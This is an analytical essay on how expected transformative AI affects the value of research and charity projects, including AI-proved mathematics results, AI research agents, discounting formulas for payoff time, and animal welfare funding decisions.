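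So a scientist and a funder need different estimates of the time gained. A scientist who learns that a rival is about to finish should count her own contribution as nearly zero and probably move on, but a funder deciding whether to support both groups or neither should count all ten years. If both groups follow the scientist's rule at once, each might leave the problem to the other. Mathematicians could make the same mistake if they all leave a problem to AI, which then fails to solve it.

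The Parisi case nearly repeated itself on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hours later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

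The parallel is imperfect. Masullo said his draft was not fit for submission, and TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, have since identified possible problems in it. If he can repair the argument, Alpöge and Claude gained only the time he would have needed to finish. If he can't, they may have gained much more, unless another AI company was close behind. OpenAI, for example, had claimed in October to have proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. Even in hindsight, nobody can yet say how many years their proof saved.

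### Uses that nobody foresees

A commenter on Häggström's post objected that Bostrom treats results as separate items, although they are connected. Google's original method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was then about a century old. A 50-year delay in discovering the theorem would not have affected Google, but a 200-year delay would have. Fermat's little theorem had no use in cryptography for more than three centuries. The commenter asked who could possibly analyse such a process and decide which results can be delayed.

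The examples partly support Bostrom. They show that b can be zero for a very long time, so an early proof gains nothing until someone finds a use for it. They also show that nobody can estimate b at the time of the work, so a mathematician who quits may be giving up something valuable without knowing it. But a stock of unused theorems is most valuable when new ones take decades to prove. If AI can prove a theorem soon after an engineer needs it, there is less reason to prove it in advance, provided the engineer knows what to ask for.

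Häggström agreed that the process is horribly complex, but he didn't think this was a reason to give up. People have to set research priorities under uncertainty, just as they make every other decision. Mathematicians already do this when they try to prove the Riemann hypothesis rather than find out whether some arbitrary, enormous interval contains an odd or even number of primes. He also denied that Bostrom wanted to direct other people's research, saying that Bostrom was only trying to attract some talent to a neglected problem. The commenter held to the narrower point that it is clear when a treatment for Ebola is needed but seldom clear when a theorem is. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust estimates of time gained more for the vaccine than for the proof.

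The same commenter argued that posing questions matters more than answering them. In the Google and cryptography cases, the commenter said, the decisive step was seeing an interesting question, which the old theorem then helped to answer. AI would therefore have to respond to "find something new and interesting" and not just to "prove the Riemann hypothesis", and the commenter doubted that it would do so soon. Häggström's reply did not address this argument.

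There is now some weak evidence that AI can pose its own research questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release itself. They told Scientific American that these questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on the point. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), written by a mathematician, is more doubtful about what AI can do. Its example is compressed sensing, the mathematics from the mid-2000s that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. The mathematician believes that today's models might have sped up the work but would not have known which questions to ask.

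### AI mathematics in 2026

The worked example uses 2032, which may already be too late a date. OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten more results on long-standing problems. In September the company claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always behave well. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a model that the public could not use. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

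If the manuscript is correct, solving one of those problems in 2027 will gain no time. For a similar problem that nobody has yet given to the model, a solution gains only the time until somebody does. It would also mean that mathematics didn't have to wait for transformative AI. Bostrom imagined leaving the eternal questions to successors after an intelligence explosion, but a system still being tested would already have solved some of them.

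The release gives less information about problems that are not in it. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 groups of results equal about 9% of that number. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish its failures, because that is how open science works. Young mathematicians need such a list because it would show where human work might still gain time.

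Many of the published results also lack an independent check. About 42% of the main ones come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Someone has to read the manuscript to check the rest. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three results within a day and revised 14 more. It withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used by the other two. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* he advises that any claim that a single AI agent solved a problem in one go be treated as unverified until others can use the model.

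Even a Lean proof can need further checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution. The article also reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, until it convinces a committee of five physicists. The Riemann proof is better established. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library ran several independent checkers on all 17 million lines and certified the result within a day.

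A false proof gains no time, and it can lose some if people stop working on a problem they think is solved. A correct proof can also do harm by coming first. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in September that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its full potential. He fears mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. If the human project was nearly finished, the AI effort brings the answer a few months sooner and may prevent whatever else the project would have produced.

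### Whether people have to understand the proof

Häggström's best objection to Bostrom was that the value of mathematics might lie in the process of discovery, and that ordinary humans might need to do the thinking. He rejected it as arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic". Music and novels may be different, because audiences may care who made them, and he admitted that he found games between chess programs much less thrilling than games between grandmasters. But almost nobody outside the profession can enjoy the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so taxpayers who fund mathematics for the sake of the process would be paying for mathematicians' pleasure.

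Another commenter didn't find the objection arbitrary, arguing that mathematicians try to understand mathematical structures and that theorems are a by-product of that effort. Häggström agreed that progress means more than a list of theorems and should include organising knowledge and passing it on to other sciences. But he asked whether it was still important that unenhanced humans do all of that.

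Many mathematicians have since had to answer this question. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, deny that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because an answer is not a solution until it has a proof that human mathematicians can understand and use. They add that mathematics also consists of building theories, asking new questions and connecting distant areas. Tao said in an October lecture, covered in The Indian Express (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*), that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and that blindly optimising for it now harms the field. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, is more optimistic and thinks AI can do much more for mathematics than prove theorems. Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, concedes that October was a bad time to be a human mathematician if the purpose of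 mathematics is to prove theorems.

Mathematicians said similar things long before AI threatened them, which is a reason not to dismiss some of this as a profession changing its standards after losing. The opinion article *Is AI going to kill math?* in the Arizona Daily Star quotes William Thurston, who wrote three decades ago that what people really want is usually understanding rather than a collection of answers. Tao also said in March, months before the Riemann proof, that the problem was prized partly because solving it would probably require a new kind of mathematics.

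The time-gained measure can account for this if it counts how much earlier people understand a result. Suppose AI proves the theorem in 2032, but people cannot follow the proof until 2040. A clear human proof in 2027 then gains 13 years of understanding, rather than the 5 years calculated earlier. The Riemann case shows such a delay. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits that he released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and as of December no journal had published a complete account that people can read. Most of the practical value may depend on people understanding the proof. Nestor Guillen of New York University, in Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată?*, expects no immediate impact from the result itself but a great many applications from the understanding it brings.

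Häggström's question still stands, though, because De Toffoli and Duede give a reason for humans to understand a proof, not to find it. An AI that explained its proofs well could supply the understanding too, and the 13 years would shrink back to 5. For now the explanations are often dreadful. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says that as a journal editor he would have put the paper on one of his favourite problems straight in the bin. Until the explanations improve, a foundation that wants to support pure mathematics could gain more time by paying people to read and rewrite the AI's proofs than by paying them to compete with it.

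## Which problems could be left to AI

To work out how much time a piece of research saves, a foundation needs to know when AI would otherwise have done the job. For a theorem, that is the date when AI can prove it. For a malaria vaccine, the date is later than its invention by AI, because the vaccine also has to pass trials, go into production and reach children in places with bad roads and no refrigerators.

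People who claim that aligned AI will solve the problems of other fields often ignore this difference. In a 2025 article on AI and other causes, Rethink Priorities asked them to explain how AI would solve problems that human intelligence hasn't. It pointed out that the claim also applies to AI safety. If a future AI will cure malaria, perhaps it will also work out how to align its successors, in which case the third applicant's project can wait too.

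### From invention to use

Rethink Priorities separates three stages: invention (coming up with a solution), innovation (making it practical and reliable) and deployment. Intelligence helps most with invention, and the later stages have delays of their own. Researchers have to wait three years to find out whether a vaccine still protects a child after three years. AI might pick better candidates, so fewer trials fail, but ethical rules will still limit what anyone can test on people. A factory needs energy and raw materials, and it takes time to build however good the plans are. Legislators can also ban a finished product. If aligned AI obeys the law, it will obey the ban, and someone will still have to campaign to lift it.

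Anthropic has run into a similar problem with software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

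1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a vaccine takes twelve years, with four for invention, five for trials and three for approval and manufacturing. If AI makes invention instantaneous, the vaccine still takes eight years, so the process is only 1.5 times as fast.

This helps the vaccine applicant's case less than it seems to. Suppose the applicant's team would find the vaccine in 2031 and AI would find the same one in 2032. Either way, the vaccine then needs eight more years to reach children, so the team's work gets it to them in 2039 instead of 2040. Slow trials don't lengthen that one-year lead, but they make it more valuable to speed up trials, because faster trials would bring AI's vaccine forward too. A foundation that expects AI to become very good at inventing vaccines might therefore do better to fund trial sites and factories.

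### A test for what AI could solve

Rethink Priorities offers a tentative test, which comes down to four questions about a project:

1. How many separate things have to go right?
2. Is AI good at each of them?
3. Will AI also help the people or forces working against the project?
4. How soon does the project pay off?

A problem may have separate scientific, economic, cultural, political or legal obstacles. The more obstacles there are, and the more independent they are, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone. Rethink Priorities is most confident about AI's ability to innovate and expects it to help with economic obstacles by making things cheaper. It is much less sure that AI will change culture or politics for the better. A project that produces benefits within a few years is usually less likely to lose its value because of AI, though some slow projects gain value if they change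 how AI itself turns out.

An example shows how the first three questions interact. Suppose solving a problem takes both a new technology and a new law, and the chances of getting them are independent. A campaign would raise the chance of the law by 10 percentage points.

| | AI stays as it is | AI guarantees the technology | AI also strengthens the law's opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the technology | 50% | 100% | 100% |
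| Chance of the law without the campaign | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| What the campaign adds to the chance of both | 5 points | 10 points | 10 points |

Even if the technology is guaranteed, the chance of success can't exceed the chance that the law passes. The campaign becomes twice as valuable (k is 2) because a new law would no longer be wasted for lack of the technology. The last column rests on the generous assumption that the campaign works as well against stronger opponents as against weak ones. If the campaign added only 5 percentage points to the law's chance of passing, AI would have left its value unchanged.

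Malaria drugs do well on the test because the main obstacle is scientific and no industry will use AI to make the parasite more resistant. Rethink Priorities notes two exceptions. Someone could design a resistant strain as a weapon, or a society transformed by AI could come to care less about malaria deaths. Someone also has to pay for the drugs and deliver them.

HIV drugs already exist and work very well, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and organisation that brought them to patients. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that this political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. That is about the size of published projections for the American aid cuts as a whole, so HIV probably accounts for only part of it. A better drug would not restore the funding, but it could reduce the need for it if it were much cheaper or if patients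 needed only one dose a year, so invention can sometimes make up for bad politics.

### Factory farming

AI might find a way to grow meat from animal cells at a fraction of the price of ordinary meat, but Rethink Priorities doubted that this would end factory farming, at least quickly. Companies would need years to build the plants, and many people have been reluctant to eat substitutes. The meat industry will also use AI to promote its products and make its farms more profitable, so AI could even make factory farming much larger. Aligned AI would not necessarily object, since most of the people it serves eat meat.

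A reader of the article thought the plants might not take long to build. AI could go straight to an efficient process, skipping decades of small improvements. It could also speed up mining and construction, and economic growth would produce many investors, some newly rich from AI. Companies could then build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years of having a design. The reader added that people might become rich enough to buy only meat from well-treated animals, or to subsidise it for everyone else.

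The reply on the authors' behalf conceded that building capacity was not a significant bottleneck, and called it a really weak part of their argument. They had in mind social and legal barriers, which might stop investors from building the plants at all. Richer people would probably buy meat from better-treated animals, as many affluent customers already do, but the authors were less confident that these customers would switch to meat grown in a laboratory. The reply also raised a possibility that favours the reader's side, which is that if companies somehow built huge capacity before the public wanted it, alternatives might become so cheap that culture changed quickly.

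After that concession, the case depends on forecasting taste and law, which is harder than forecasting construction. The technology also affects the barriers, which the table treats as independent of it. A very cheap substitute gives shoppers a reason to change their minds, but it also gives farmers a stronger reason to demand a ban.

A more radical reply is that AI able to remake the economy would also campaign and lobby better than people, so there is little reason to assume that today's farm lobby would keep its power. This may well be right about superintelligence, but the AI could campaign for either side. If it does what its owners want, which side it takes depends on who they are. The hen campaign is therefore a poor candidate for leaving to AI, unless the foundation has some reason to expect those owners to care about hens.

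### How much research AI can do alone

The test relies on AI being good at invention. The best evidence about this outside mathematics comes from AI research, the field AI companies are trying hardest to automate. It should also be one of the easier sciences to automate, because most of its experiments run on computers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it usually handles. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power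 for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing setups that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical help they needed was a fix for a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

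The main problem was how the agents responded when an idea ran into trouble. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A reviewing agent rejected every draft, and the writing agents added caveats when they needed to rethink the study. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made most of the same mistakes, though it spent the whole budget in just over two days.

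Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team, including the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will come soon, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose this as a possible bias. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. But the failures were obvious. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have ruled them out.

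The companies' own figures give a different impression. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

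OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by its human researchers. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once. Humans still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

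METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had already raised the problem that almost all such evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

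Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code as before, but its models improve only about twice as fast. Amdahl's formula gives this result if AI made about half of the work 45 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The comparison is rough, because the two figures have different starting dates and more code does not necessarily mean more work done. But people are clearly still slowing things down. An Anthropic study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* found that AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

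These figures are compatible with the two rejected papers because the companies count tasks that people have already chosen and defined, while Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could decide what evidence would settle a question and start again when the evidence was poor. For a foundation, this suggests that AI will take over searches for a measurable target, such as a molecule that kills the malaria parasite, before it takes over choosing which questions to ask.

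That gap could close quickly, as it already has on narrower tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing published results from the original code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had near-perfect scores fifteen months later. Companies can train a system on almost anything they can grade automatically, and the reviewing agent might serve as an automatic grader of research, since it noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. But both papers it reviewed were bad, so it might reject good ones too. If it can tell good research from bad, the agents' poor judgement may not last long. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

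### Problems that alignment would not solve

*We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that would remain even if companies learned to make AI reliably do what they intend. People could misuse AI, or AI could treat animals badly because its makers never thought about them. AI systems might be able to suffer. Conflicts between powerful systems could cause suffering on a vast scale, and humans could gradually lose their influence. Malevolent people could take control, or humanity could be wrong about ethics.

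Dickens argues that ordinary research will not solve these problems if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Nobody can tell how much progress they are making on such problems or how much work remains, and philosophers have made little progress on some comparable questions in 300 years. Failing to solve any one of the several problems could also be catastrophic. If there were seven independent problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all would be 21%.

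One commenter thought most of the problems on the list could be solved. Getting AI to care about animals, for example, is partly a matter of persuading companies to include that value, and Claude already shows some concern for animals. The commenter thought only moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare were as intractable as Dickens thinks. That seems fair, and it weakens Dickens's claim about research on the more practical problems. It doesn't help much with moral error, which could spoil the whole future by itself.

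Another commenter replied that a superintelligence with good values would probably solve the remaining problems, and that nothing else would matter if it were badly misaligned. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" to mean either an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it, or an AI that does what people want. He believes almost nobody is working on the first. Most moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues, so an AI that does what people want could fully understand the argument against it and still run the farms. The commenter's reply therefore holds only if companies aim to give AI good values, which is more ambitious than making it obedient.

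Dickens considers several alternatives to ordinary research. Companies could stop at roughly human-level AI and use it to work on the problems before building anything more powerful. Or researchers could try to steer a superintelligence towards solving philosophy. Training it to do this would be difficult because experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but they may not be able to tell whether he is better than Hume, and the answers needed would have to be better than either philosopher's. AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so superintelligence could arrive before the philosophical problems are solved. Dickens would prefer to pause AI development, although he doubts that a pause is achievable or that people would use the time well, since most of them don't care about several of the problems on his list.

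Some questions can wait for better minds, as Bostrom suggested, but others can't. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about issues such as new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people cannot always leave these challenges to future AI. The question of who should control the first superintelligence, for example, cannot wait until one exists, because by then it will already be under someone's control or no one's.

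Alignment could be left to AI only in part. OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, in which case some of the third applicant's work can wait. But a company has to trust the AI before relying on its research into whether AI can be trusted, so somebody has to solve enough of the problem first, at least for the system that will do the rest.

### Unfinished work as guidance for AI

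*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for starting research that people have no hope of finishing in time. Its main example is agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions, which could take humans decades to turn into anything practical. If AI becomes able to do research within a few years, people can use a half-developed theory to direct it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument holds even if AI is certain to arrive soon.

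The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports this in part, since their agents were much better at carrying out research than at choosing a direction. But the agents failed even though they started with a clear question that experts had thought about for months. An unfinished agenda would need more than a good question to be of much use to them. It might also include which approaches have failed and what would count as a convincing result.

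Commenters disagreed about whether anyone would take up the unfinished work. One argued that the AI companies would decide what their AI researchers study, so an agenda that the companies don't respect would be wasted. Another replied that several companies compete closely and sell access to their models, so outside researchers could use those. A third thought companies might stop selling access to their best models once these became dangerous or too valuable. OpenAI's October mathematics results support this last worry, since they came from a model that the public could not use.

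A different critic agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such research by a factor of about ten (a k of 0.1). Deep theory takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems, and a mistaken theory might do harm by sending a great deal of AI labour in the wrong direction. The critic also wondered whether researchers like the argument because it justifies what they were already doing. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument, though it could still be right.

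The same reasoning extends beyond AI safety, and it may be stronger there. One commenter applied it to research on ageing, which relies on following people for decades. AI could analyse the records very quickly, but it can't go back and take measurements that nobody took. Rethink Priorities gives the similar example of finding out how common foot sores are among farmed chickens, which sensors and cameras may do one day but people still do more cheaply. By contrast, another commenter suggested putting off projects that mostly require engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

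## Research that pays off before or after AI transforms a field

Most projects do good only if people can use the results before AI transforms or ends the field, which it could do by solving the problem, changing the conditions the project relies on, or causing a catastrophe. An unfinished theory may be an exception, because it could help an AI researcher.

A foundation therefore has to consider each project's payoff time, the delay between funding it and seeing its benefits. A bed net works from the first night, but the vaccine in the earlier example takes twelve years to reach children, and AI could transform malaria research in that time.

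### Discounting by arrival date

To allow for this, the foundation can take the benefit it expects in each year and multiply it by the probability that AI has not yet overturned the field. The sum of these products is what the project can expect to achieve before the change. The foundation then adds whatever would survive the change. (This is the time-gained measure with an uncertain end date.)

For a project with the same benefit every year, let s be the average of those probabilities over the years in which the benefits arrive, and r the share of a year's benefit that survives once AI has overturned the field. The fraction of the project's value that remains is:

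k = s + r(1 − s)

The easiest way to calculate s is to assume that AI has the same chance of arriving every year. If there is an even chance that it arrives within m years, the probability that it has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m), which halves every m years. The yearly chance of arrival is about 11% if m is 6 and a little under 3% if m is 24.

Suppose that bed nets last 3 years, that the hen campaign improves farms from year 4 to year 14, and that the vaccine protects children from year 12 until something better replaces it in year 32. If nothing survives the change (r = 0), they keep these shares of their value:

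| | Median arrival 6 years away | 12 years away | 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, years 0 to 3 | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Hen campaign, years 4 to 14 | 37% | 60% | 77% |
| Vaccine, years 12 to 32 | 10% | 30% | 54% |

If the median estimate for when AI overturns the field is 6 years away, there is a 25% chance that it hasn't happened when the first child gets the vaccine, and a 2.5% chance that it still hasn't by year 32. Bringing the whole project forward by six years would double its expected value, which is another reason to pay for faster trials.

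The result also depends heavily on r. AI might transform the economy while malaria still kills children and nobody makes a better vaccine. If half of the vaccine's later benefit survived, the vaccine would keep 55% of its value instead of 10%, about the same improvement as moving the median forecast from 6 years away to 24. A foundation could therefore learn as much from asking what would survive as from refining its forecast of the date. For limits on biological materials, r might even be above 1, since AI could make those limits more useful.

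### Forecasts of the arrival date

Both ends of the table match current forecasts. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 in August 2025. By July 2026 it had moved only to October 2032, about 6 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median forecast was 2050, or 24 years away.

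The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. If AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving that fits both answers, the median date without the 2100 condition is about 32 years away, and the vaccine keeps about 63% of its value. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

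Neither forecast is about malaria or hens. AI might transform a field before reaching the forecasters' threshold, as seems to be happening in parts of mathematics, or years afterward.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even people known for short timelines are less certain than they sound. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks. But he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and a 10% chance of being more than 25 years away.

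Assuming a constant yearly chance probably makes very late arrival look too unlikely. With a median in 2032, it implies a one in four chance that AI arrives after 2038. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a one in four chance that it arrives after December 2041. If the formula uses their estimate for the years after 2032, the vaccine keeps about 17% of its value instead of 10%.

There are good reasons to expect the yearly chance to fall eventually. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that some of the recent growth in computing power came from redirecting existing chip production towards AI, which companies can't keep doing indefinitely. He thinks that if more computing power hasn't produced extremely capable AI by the early or mid-2030s, building it may require new ideas, which could take a long time to find.

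### Faster spending on health and animals

Many of the best projects in global health and animal welfare pay off slowly. One model for donors in these fields compares slow projects, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, with fast ones, such as pain relief, whose benefits end within a year. In its main example, the best fast projects do five times as much good as the best slow ones in the first year, but a quarter as much in the long run. Under the model, the sooner transformative AI is expected, the more a donor should spend on fast projects. The donor might also get a year's warning, and would then spend everything on fast projects.

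Fast projects do more expected good only if AI timelines are very short, though. Suppose a schooling programme does 1 unit of good a year for 20 years, while the same money spent on pain relief does 5 units within a year. If the chance of transformative AI arriving is constant from year to year, pain relief does more expected good only if the median arrival is about three years away or less.

One reader thought it was close to parody for a donor who learned that AGI was imminent to rush out short-lived welfare improvements when the same money could help people prepare for it. The model's author replied that the idea would seem more reasonable as AGI approached. Such spending would be hard to justify if the donor could do something useful about AI, but that depends on whether work on AI would do more good, which discounting by AGI's arrival date can't settle.

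A funder can also respond by changing which obstacles it works on. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) advises funders to ask what would hold their field back if science suddenly sped up. Conrad makes grants for alternatives to animal products, where AI could make it much easier to develop meat grown from cells. Work on regulation, like the campaign for a new law in the earlier example, would then become more valuable.

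Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly work on AI, recommended much steeper discounting in a short review for the animal charity Anima International. They expect almost everything to have changed by about 2035. They therefore advise advocates to ignore any benefits after the change unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last (in the formula, r is zero by default). Their example is a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. After a radical transformation of the economy, McDonald's might break the promise or no longer exist.

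This makes a big difference to estimates of how much good a campaign does. The median estimate was that Anima's campaigns in Poland would secure commitments that stayed relevant for 37 years. When Vaintrob and West applied a discount of roughly 10% a year for obsolescence, the figure fell to 9 years. They suggested that a very simple rule might be workable, which was to give no value to anything that pays off after more than ten years. They had spent only about three days on the review and presented its conclusions as best guesses.

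A commenter thought zero was too low and listed six possible futures for 2050. In the first three, the McDonald's promise no longer matters because humans have become digital minds, food has changed completely, or people no longer want McDonald's. In the fourth, the world changes radically but people still want cheap, familiar food, and the company has no obvious reason to go back to caged hens. In the fifth, AGI is about as important as the internet, and in the sixth, it never arrives. The commenter didn't think the first three were obviously more likely than the last three.

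Only four of the futures involve a transformation, and the promise survives in one of them, so equal weights give an r of 25%. Including the last two futures would raise r to about a half, but AI never transforms the field in those, and s already accounts for them. With an r of 25% and a median 6 years away, the hen campaign keeps 53% of its value instead of 37%. Equal weights are arbitrary, but West and Vaintrob's choice of zero also needs justifying.

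Projects for animals also vary a lot in speed, as *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* shows. A machine that stuns animals before slaughter helps as soon as someone installs it, while a new cage-free barn can take months or years to build. Persuading people to eat less beef may not reduce the number of cattle for 18 to 22 months, because farmers are already raising the animals for that period. Switching to slower-growing chickens could take years, because farmed birds come from several generations of breeding stock. But a commenter who works on corporate commitments said enough slower-growing stock now exists to expand within a year or two.

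The same commenter pointed out that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the method of slaughter. If the median estimate for when AI transforms the field is 6 years away, starting two years later reduces a project's value by only about 21%, so the slower reform needs to be only about 1.3 times as good to justify the delay.

### Actions that last beyond the change

Some projects might keep their value because AI makes their results permanent. Vaintrob and West thought the most promising research in this area was on preventing bad decisions from becoming permanent. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which can keep farming profitable even when too few people want the meat. A similar law, perhaps with AI enforcing it, could preserve factory farms after people no longer need them. They also worried about well-meant agreements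 that protect "historical practices". But they had found no concrete opportunity they would confidently fund.

They were less enthusiastic about giving AI systems pro-animal values, because companies may train future systems by completely different methods, and competition may affect how animals are treated more than any system's values do. Such values could even do harm, since an AI with fixed ideas about what is good for farmed animals might keep some farming going when it would otherwise have died out. They preferred encouraging general moral reasoning to teaching specific rules about hens.

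Research on wild animals may stay useful longer than a company's promise. *Transformative AI and wild animals* argues that measures of welfare, baseline records and clearer concepts could guide AI systems whenever they arrive. The paper still recommends changing research priorities to put more emphasis on collecting data. Vaintrob and West likewise expected wild animals to matter more after the change, since people might keep them out of affection for nature long after a new technology had replaced farm animals.

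### Whether AI settles the case for short-term work

An animal welfare donor argued in March 2026 that transformative AI does not by itself justify choosing short-term projects. Someone who gives a long-term project only a 10% chance of remaining relevant should still prefer it if it would then do more than ten times as much good as the short-term alternative. The donor added that fifteen-year projects were already risky, because they depend on lasting funding, political stability and public institutions.

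Suppose a project depends on five such conditions, each with an independent 98% chance of surviving any given year. The chance that all five last fifteen years is 22%. Including the risk from AI, with a median arrival 12 years away, lowers this to about 9%. AI more than halves the project's chances, but ordinary risks had already removed most of the project's value. A donor who overlooked those risks may now think AI is the reason to prefer quick results, when the ordinary risks already justified that preference.

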